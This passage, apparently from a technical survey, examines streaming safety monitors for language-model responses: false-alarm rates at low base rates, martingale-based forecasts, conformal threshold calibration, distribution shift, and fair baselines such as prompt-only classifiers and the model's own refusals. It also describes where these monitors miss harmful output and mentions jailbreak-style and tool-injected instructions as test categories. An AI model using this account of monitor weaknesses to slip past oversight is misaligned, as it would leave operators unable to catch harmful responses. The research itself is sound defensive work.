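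Smoothing averages out noise. A moving average that gives the newest score a weight w reduces the variance of independent noise to w/(2 − w) of its original value. *AERIC* uses a weight of 0.3, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 42% of its original value but reduces correlated noise less.

Both techniques reduce lead time, and neither prevents a false alarm when the score is wrong for a long stretch. A 30-token passage on treating an overdose may score high throughout, which would trigger a false alarm under any rule that requires two or three flagged tokens.

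### When unsafe responses are rare

A false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that a monitor flags. This differs from the share of alarms that are wrong, which also depends on how common unsafe responses are.

In Karnik and Bansal's tests, the tube version of BRT-Align correctly classified 98.5% of unsafe and 75.0% of safe responses from Llama2-7b. About 14% of that model's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were unsafe. The table applies the two accuracy rates to 10,000 responses. Karnik and Bansal do not report the resulting counts.

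| Unsafe share of all responses | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1,379 | 2,150 | 39% |
| 1% | 99 | 2,475 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,498 | 0.4% |

Catching more unsafe responses would barely help, since the 39% in the first row would stay at 39% even if the monitor caught all of them. With the final-label version of BRT-Align, which wrongly flags fewer safe responses, 49% of alarms would be right at the 14% base rate and 6% at the 1% rate. For half the alarms to be right at the 1% rate, a monitor would have to flag no more than about 1% of safe responses.

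The table assumes that the monitor's accuracy stays the same as unsafe responses become rarer. This is probably pessimistic, because many BeaverTails prompts invite harmful answers, while a request for a recipe is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

A monitor can rank cases well overall and still fail at low false-alarm rates. Gao tested a monitor for high-stakes user inputs with an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught only 64% of the high-stakes inputs. Another monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92. Again with a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

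AUROC barely falls when a few safe cases have very high scores, but they can force the threshold above the scores of most unsafe cases. The agent test made this more likely because each case included ten attempts at the same task, and one high score among its safe attempts counted as a false alarm.

### What an exact forecast would guarantee

Mistakes on individual tokens add up as a response gets longer. An exact future-risk score would not have this problem. Let V_t be the true probability, given the first t tokens, that the finished response will be unsafe. If the model samples its next token, V_t must equal the average of the values that could follow:

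V_t = E[V_{t+1}]

Suppose the risk is 20%, and the next token will either raise it to 60% with probability 0.2 or lower it to 10% with probability 0.8. The average risk after the next token is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which equals the current risk. If the average were anything else, the original forecast would have been wrong. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, always equals its current value.

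The property limits how often the score can cross a threshold. Suppose the risk starts at 1%, the alarm threshold is 50%, and F is the share of responses that the monitor ever flags. Each flagged response has a score of at least 0.5 at the alarm, and no unflagged response can have a score below zero. The average over all of them must still be 0.01, so:

0.5 × F ≤ 0.01, which gives F ≤ 0.02

The monitor therefore flags at most 2% of responses, however long they are. The score at the alarm is the probability that the response will be unsafe, so at least half of the alarms are correct, and false alarms affect at most 1% of all responses. The monitor flags every unsafe response, because the score of an unsafe response must reach 1 by the last token, but the alarm may come only then.

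With a threshold of 10%, the monitor could flag up to 10% of responses, and at least one in ten alarms would be right. Raising the threshold to 90% would lower the maximum flagged to 1.1% of responses and raise the minimum share of correct alarms to nine in ten. When prompts differ in risk, the limit on F still holds if the average starting risk replaces 1%.

This guarantee holds only if the forecast describes the deployed model, the judge is correct, and the score is exact at every prefix. Each condition is likely to fail in practice.

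StreamGuard doesn't meet the first condition, because Kavumba and colleagues trained it on rollouts from a mix of four models instead of the deployed model. Even with rollouts from the deployed model, changing the temperature, the system prompt or the model version can cause a mismatch.

A faulty judge causes false alarms even when the forecast is exact, because the score predicts the judge's verdict rather than whether the response is unsafe. Suppose 1% of responses are unsafe and the judge also labels 2% of the safe ones unsafe. The score will start at about 3%, so the monitor could flag up to 6% of responses. As few as one in six flagged responses would actually be unsafe.

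Errors in the score can cause many false alarms even when they are small on average, because the alarm depends on the highest score in the response. For example, a score might correctly be 1% at almost every token but jump to 50% for no reason at one token in a thousand. Its average over all tokens would be 1.05%, which looks well calibrated, but if the jumps are independent, the monitor would flag 39% of 500-token responses.

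An operator can test the martingale property without a judge. Across many responses sampled from the deployed model, the average score should be the same at token 100 as at token 1, if each response that ends earlier keeps its final score. If the average rises, the score is wrong somewhere. Passing the test doesn't prove that the score is right, since a score that never changed would also pass.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

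Since no learned score is exact, researchers usually set the threshold on data they did not use for training. *AERIC* chooses the threshold that flags the most harmful responses within their first 16 tokens while flagging at most 10% of safe ones. With Qwen3-8B's hidden states, this method caught 89.8% of the harmful responses in the held-out data. Lowering the limit to 5% reduced the share caught to 76.6%.

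Those percentages describe the held-out responses, and the rate on new ones could be higher by chance. Schirmer and colleagues use two methods that allow for this. Their monitor raises an alarm when a safety score first falls below a threshold. Their more permissive method, conformal risk control, picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of safe responses in the held-out data, k is the number of these that the monitor flags, and ε is the permitted false-alarm rate. If n is 100 and ε is 5%, the monitor may flag at most four of the safe responses. The false-alarm rate on new responses, averaged over the held-out sets that researchers could have drawn, is then at most 5%.

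An unlucky calibration set can still give a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds the limit. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports a video monitor that raised alarms on 3.5% of harmless streams, although its threshold was chosen with 112 calibration streams to give a 1% rate.

The stricter method calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and requires the bound to stay within ε. Researchers can then be, for example, 95% confident that the threshold they chose meets the limit, but this takes more data. Gao gives the minimum number of independent safe cases as log δ / log(1 − ε), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With ε and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 59, because a threshold that flags 5% of safe cases has a 0.95^59, or 4.8%, chance of flagging none of them. With δ still at 5%, a 1% limit requires 299 cases and a 0.1%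 limit requires 2,995.

Schirmer and colleagues also compare their methods with the sequential test in *E-valuator* (2025), which uses a different martingale:

M_t = p_unsafe(s₁, …, s_t) / p_safe(s₁, …, s_t)

The s values are the scores so far, and each p is the probability density of that sequence of scores among unsafe or safe responses. Among safe responses, M averages 1 at every step, so it can reach 20 in at most one in 20 of them. Raising an alarm at M = 20 therefore limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, regardless of how long the response is or how rare unsafe responses are. The alarm may still be unlikely to be right, because if 1% of responses are unsafe and M is exactly 20, the chance that the response will be unsafe is only about 17%.

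The two densities are unknown in practice, so *E-valuator* trains a classifier at each step to estimate their ratio. In one test by Schirmer and colleagues, on mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B, this version exceeded its false-alarm limit at both the 5% and 10% settings. A second version, which takes its threshold from held-out data, stayed within both limits.

The single-threshold methods met their guarantees on solutions by Mistral-7B and Claude Haiku 4.5 and on two sets of harmful text. They also raised alarms earlier than both versions of *E-valuator*. They flagged wrong mathematics solutions after about half of the text, a share that, like SCM's 18%, is not a lead time. However, *E-valuator* detected more of these solutions.

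A limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the limit. On FineHarm, Schirmer and colleagues used scores from a version of SCM trained on that dataset and caught nearly all the unsafe responses. On conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, they used the general-purpose Llama Guard and caught fewer than 80%. An operator who worries more about missed harm can use the same methods to limit misses instead, but they then put no limit on false alarms. In the mathematics tests, a low limit on misses produced many false alarms.

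### When the traffic changes

These guarantees assume that new responses resemble the held-out ones. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or higher would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, describes a threshold that flagged none of 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On new legitimate tasks with different wording and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

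A shift in prompts can also make a monitor flag too few responses. De Negri and colleagues set their probes to flag 5% of healthy responses. The probes flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy responses to new prompts from the same sources, but less than 1% when the prompts came from other sources. For the Llama probe that reads the model's unmodified hidden states, the share of detected failures with an alarm before the onset also fell, from 59% to 20%.

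*AERIC* applied the threshold from its held-out data to two sets of harmful prompts. On one of them, HarmBench, its monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The gap may partly reflect a more permissive threshold, because the comparison didn't match false-alarm rates. *AERIC* used a 10% false-alarm limit for its own monitor but ran Qwen3Guard-Stream with its built-in decision rule. Since every prompt was harmful, the test couldn't show whether the *AERIC* monitor's false-alarm rate had stayed near 10%.

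Tests on ordinary harmless traffic can understate how often a monitor raises false alarms for people who ask about sensitive subjects. Researchers therefore also test monitors on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, such as an answer about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest includes responses of this kind. Kavumba and colleagues found that the StreamGuard versions they tested flagged between 4.5% and 11.6% of the harmless XSTest responses. The smallest version, with 0.3 billion parameters, flagged the most.

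XSTest rates help show which users get the false alarms, but they don't predict how often a monitor will interrupt ordinary users. Suppose 2% of a service's safe responses resemble XSTest, and the monitor wrongly flags 4.5% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is 0.19%, but nearly half of the false alarms fall on that 2%. Gao found a similar concentration in a small test. One monitor raised false alarms on 2 of 75 cases, and both involved tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

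### Responding to an uncertain alarm

*AERIC* lets the operator decide what happens after an alarm. The operator could stop the model, have it ask a clarifying question, switch to a more cautious way of answering, or call in a human reviewer. The paper warns that sudden stops can leave users with confusing fragments, and that overly cautious systems refuse harmless requests where people may need careful support.

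An operator can match the action to the risk by using more than one threshold. For example, a service could pause the display and run a check when the score reaches 5%, but stop the response only at 50%. If the score is exact and starts at 1%, at most 20% of responses would be paused and at most 2% would reach 50%.

The check could be a second judge, as in TrajGuard and FreoStream. The 1% row of the BRT-Align table has 99 correct alarms and 2,475 false ones. A judge that upheld 95% of the correct alarms and cancelled 95% of the false ones would leave about 94 correct and 124 false, raising the share of correct alarms from 4% to 43%. This assumes the judge is as accurate on flagged responses as on others. A judge trained on similar data would probably make some of the same mistakes as the monitor and so cancel fewer false alarms.

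The service could also discard the latest text and have the model regenerate it, as the CARE framework does. *E-valuator* suggests this kind of resampling as a future use for its test. If the risk at the alarm was 30%, a new continuation from the same point would be safe 70% of the time. Steering also lets the response continue, although BRT-Align's steered responses were often less coherent.

Human review becomes impractical at high alarm rates. At the rates in the 1% row, a service that produces a million responses a day would send about 257,000 of them to reviewers. If the second judge screened those responses first, about 22,000 would still reach reviewers.

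## Which baselines show that a forecast adds something

A monitor can stay within its false-alarm limit and still add nothing over a method that needs less compute. Researchers check for this by comparing the monitor with baselines, which are existing monitors or deliberately simple methods applied to the same task. The choice of baseline determines what they can conclude if the monitor does better.

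### The usual comparisons

Most papers compare their monitor with response-level guards such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. A guard that judges the finished response has read more text than any forecaster, so a forecaster that matches it is accurate, but the comparison does not measure timing. Some papers, including *AERIC*, also run the same guards on growing prefixes of the response. Because these guards were trained on complete responses, beating them may show only that training on partial text helps.

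Streaming guards such as Qwen3Guard-Stream are stronger baselines because they are trained on partial text. Comparing a forecaster with one of these guards comes closest to testing it against a boundary detector. But the two monitors usually also differ in base model, training data and threshold, and any of these could explain the result. Comparisons between control-theory methods have shown less so far, because the two methods that Karnik and Bansal tested against BRT-Align, SaP and RE-Control, were mainly designed for steering and were poor monitors at their default settings.

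### Four harder baselines

Other baselines are rarer, although most of them take little work to build:

| Baseline | What it reads | What a monitor shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only classifier | The prompt | It does more than recognise dangerous requests |
| Text classifier trained on the same prefixes and labels | The prompt and the response so far | Its advantage comes from its input or design, not from its labels |
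| Alarm at a fixed token | The number of tokens so far | It does not depend on differences in length |
| The model's own refusal | The opening of the response | It does more than detect whether the model is refusing |

The fixed-token alarm can do very well when safe and unsafe responses differ in length. Suppose 90% of unsafe responses run past 100 tokens, but only 10% of safe ones do because most of them are short refusals. An alarm at token 101 then catches 90% of the unsafe responses with a false-alarm rate of 10%, even though it ignores the text. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a paper on monitors for robots, reports that on one set of tasks, elapsed time alone would have flagged every failure with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%, presumably because failed attempts run until the time limit. When the paper's evaluation removes this advantage, elapsed time ranks failures no better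 than chance.

De Negri and colleagues found the same problem with repetition loops. One of their baselines flags only the last token of a response that reaches the length limit, and it has a nearly perfect AUROC but can never give a warning. The other five baselines are formulas that measure repetition in the text or the model's confidence. None of the six warned much more often than alarms at random positions. Probes on two of the three models, however, raised their first alarm before most loops, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead. This is good evidence that the probes anticipate something, but the baselines had no learned weights, so the result doesn't show whether a text classifier trained on the same labels would have warned as early.

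The model's own refusals are a baseline because a monitor adds nothing when it flags a request that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, phrased each of 647 harmful requests indirectly, directly and bluntly, and sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma 4 31B. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once, but only 12 of the blunt ones. With each monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 4% of those it answered. A linear probe on the model's hidden states caught 67% and 21%, respectively. Both monitors did worse on the requests that the model answered, where the operator most needed them, and a single detection rate over all the requests would have hidden this.

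### AERIC's test on harmful prompts

*AERIC* counts how often each monitor raises an alarm on responses to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. These are the shares of responses with an alarm by token 8 and by token 64:

| Monitor | Qwen3-8B, token 8 | Qwen3-8B, token 64 | Gemma 4 E4B, token 8 | Gemma 4 E4B, token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC | 57.5% | 64.4% | 34.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 4.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 32.8% |
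| WildGuard on prefixes | 13.1% | 14.4% | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| ShieldGemma on prefixes | 3.1% | 21.9% | 2.8% | 20.9% |

AERIC's lead on Qwen3-8B is large, but part of it probably comes from unmatched thresholds, since only AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe responses. Text that Qwen3Guard-Stream rated "controversial" also didn't count as an alarm.

The test also doesn't separate refusals from harmful answers, so an alarm counts as a success even if the model refused. The models were instructed to answer directly, without refusals or safety disclaimers, but *AERIC* doesn't report how many of the responses were harmful. If, for example, 96 of Qwen3-8B's 320 responses (30%) were safe, then between 110 and 206 of AERIC's 206 alarms would have been correct (53% to 100%).

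Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged three times as many responses from Gemma as from Qwen3-8B, and WildGuard flagged more than twice as many, while AERIC flagged fewer from Gemma. Gemma may have given more harmful answers, in which case many of AERIC's alarms on Qwen3-8B were false. But ShieldGemma flagged about the same share of responses from both models, and AERIC used a different threshold for each model. Labelling the responses as harmful or safe would show how many of AERIC's alarms were false.

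The timing of AERIC's alarms suggests that it relies heavily on the prompt. Of its 206 alarms on Qwen3-8B, 184 came within the first eight tokens and the other 22 came in the next 56. After eight tokens, the monitor could have detected the topic of the request and whether the model was going to comply, but little of the answer's content.

Karne's results roughly show what a prompt-only classifier would catch. The 647 requests came from HarmBench and two other sets. Four text guards that read only the prompt flagged 74% to 89% of the directly worded versions, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts. All four rates are above AERIC's 64.4%, and these guards would have acted before the model wrote anything. The comparison is loose because the two false-alarm limits apply to different kinds of harmless text. The guards also flagged only 15% to 59% of the indirectly worded versions.

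AERIC's support and prompt-relative heads may keep it from relying too much on the prompt, because both learn from safe responses to harmful prompts. To test this, *AERIC* would need a prompt-only classifier with the same 10% limit and a count of alarms on safe responses to the same prompts.

### Latent monitors at a matched false-alarm rate

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) ran a much stricter comparison in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, though for monitors that judge prompts. They tested 38 ways of reading harm from hidden states, which they call readers, on 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The readers used either the last token of the user's request or the last of the fixed formatting tokens between the request and the model's reply.

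The main reader is Latent Guard, which averages the hidden states of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones at every layer and compares each new prompt with both averages:

score = mean over layers of [cos(h, μ_harm) − cos(h, μ_safe)]

Here h is the new prompt's hidden state, μ_harm and μ_safe are the two averages, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Latent Guard's developers reported that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. If so, the monitor might catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

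On ordinary test prompts, every reader was nearly perfect. Mishra and colleagues therefore used 2,248 prompts reworded to be misleading about whether they were harmful. Of these, 1,712 were harmful and used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak templates. The other 536 were harmless but used the same kind of templates or alarming words, as in a request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay.

Each model's own refusals served as a baseline with a fixed false-alarm rate. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For each model, the team set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as that model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts each monitor caught. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

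| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The word-frequency classifier weights each word or word pair by how often it occurs in the prompt and how rare it is elsewhere. It ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model. It was trained on 2,000 examples per class and Latent Guard on only 100, but training Latent Guard on the same 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe, also trained on 2,000 per class, did better than the word-frequency classifier. It performed about as well as a classifier trained on the same examples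 using general-purpose text embeddings of the prompts.

Latent Guard did much better just before the reply, where it caught 43.9% of the harmful prompts. Its median gain over refusal within a model was 7.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between the two medians in the table because those were calculated separately. It was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

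To find out where the gain came from, the team took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_A be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt A refused than to one A answered, and π_B the same for B. The test statistic is:

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both monitors give every prompt the same score, Π is 0, because A refused exactly the prompts that B answered, so a π_A of 0.7 means a π_B of 0.3. If each monitor follows its own model, with a π_A of 0.75 and a π_B of 0.70, Π is 0.45. Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply, compared with 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

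Of the 38 readers, those that followed their model's decision were the ones that beat refusal. Readers with a Π of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 points, and readers with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. When a linear probe just before the reply was trained on more harm labels, its gain fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000, and its Π fell too. One would expect this if the useful signal at that position is the coming refusal rather than a separate judgment of harm.

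A monitor that tracks refusal can still beat a baseline that uses the model's own refusals, because the model can come close to refusing and then answer, and a near-refusal raises the monitor's score. The Latent Guard comparison also counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. Some of Latent Guard's gain therefore comes from the limits of the phrase list, not from judging prompts better than the model does.

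Hidden states at the end of the request had a clear advantage only on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. There, a linear probe on those states had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and it was ahead in all 15 models. The study tested only simple probes at single positions, and a typical model's threshold depended on about 24 flagged harmless prompts.

### How far this applies to monitors that follow a response

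These monitors stop reading before the model starts its response, so their results can't be used to measure what reading the response would add. The results are most relevant to very early forecasts. ForeSight reads the hidden states just one token later, and most of AERIC's alarms on Qwen3-8B come within eight tokens.

A monitor meant to judge requests independently fails if it copies the model's decision about whether to refuse, but a forecaster should follow that decision because it is meant to predict what the model will do. A prompt's label and the outcome of the interaction can often differ, and *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* measures this gap across seven models.

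A forecaster has to beat a simple rule that flags a response when a prompt classifier rates the request harmful and the response doesn't open with a refusal. The audit by Mishra and colleagues suggests that this rule would raise many false alarms, since only 13 of the 135 unrefused replies to harmful prompts gave harmful help. A forecaster that could pick out those 13 would add something that neither the prompt nor the lack of a refusal provides.

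### Studies in which probes beat text

Several studies, including Chan and colleagues' work on reasoning models, report that forecasts from hidden states are better than forecasts from text. Gao compared monitors that use only information visible from outside the model with ones that also read its hidden states. On 762 requests unlike those in the training data, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%, adding hidden states raised the share of cases caught from 62.3% to 70.7% and lowered the actual false-alarm rate from 3.3% to 2.1%. With a 10% limit, the gain in cases caught shrank to 3.4 points. Gao describes the baseline without hidden states as restricted, so a stronger text classifier might do as well as the monitors that read them.

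ForeSight easily beat the RoBERTa text classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels, but RoBERTa never saw the prompt. RoBERTa also seems to have learned nothing in most of the tests, because its scores match those of a classifier that calls every response safe. If such a classifier is right for a share p of responses, its F1 averaged over both classes is p/(1 + p). On HarmEval with Llama 3.1 8B, RoBERTa's accuracy was 60.47%, which gives an F1 of 37.68, exactly the published figure. The formula also gives the published F1 in five of the other nine tests.

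Wang and colleagues also applied ForeSight's classifier, which they had trained on a later hidden state, to the state before the first token without retraining it. Its accuracy fell. They take this as a sign that the first token adds information, but the drop may only reflect the mismatch between the two states.

Huang and colleagues came closer to a fair test by comparing the full ProbGuard with a text-only version. The text-only version did almost as well, but neither version read hidden states.

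A model computes its hidden states from the prefix, so in principle a large enough text classifier could recover any information a probe uses. The probe's practical advantage is that the model has already done the computation, and the result is specific to that model. Researchers could measure this advantage by fine-tuning a strong language model on the prompt and partial response, using the probe's labels, and comparing the two on unfamiliar prompts. If the text classifier did as well as the probe, the probe would still take less compute to run, but there would be much less support for claims that harm can be detected in hidden states before it can be detected in the text.

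A more decisive test would adapt the pairing of models that Mishra and colleagues used. Researchers would give two models the same prefixes, sample rollouts from each, and keep the prefixes that usually lead to harm with one model but not the other. A single text classifier gives each prefix one score, so it can't predict both outcomes correctly. Probes could predict both, but they would also have to beat separate text classifiers trained on each model's outcomes.

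Researchers also rarely test whether monitors withstand attackers who adapt to them.

### The smallest fair comparison

A fair comparison needs the same responses, labels and false-alarm rate for every method. It could run as follows:

1. Have the deployed model finish its responses to harmful, sensitive but harmless, and ordinary prompts, with no monitor able to stop them.
2. Label each response as safe or unsafe and mark the onset. The judge should not be one of the competing monitors or a close relative of one.
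3. On half of the prompts, set every threshold to flag the same share of safe responses. A baseline without an adjustable threshold, such as the refusal rule, fixes the rate that the others have to match.
4. On the other half, report each method's actual false-alarm rate, the share of unsafe responses it catches before the onset, and the share it catches at all.

The methods should include the forecaster, a streaming guard and the four harder baselines.

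A test comparing a forecaster with a text classifier can be fairly small if both are run on the same responses. Suppose both are tested on the same 200 unsafe responses. The forecaster catches 30 that the classifier misses, and the classifier catches 10 that the forecaster misses. The forecaster's lead is 20 responses, or 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(30 + 10), or 6.3 responses, so the lead is more than three standard errors. If the methods had been tested on separate sets of 200 responses, with the forecaster catching 70% and the classifier 60%, the same 10-point lead would be only about two standard errors.
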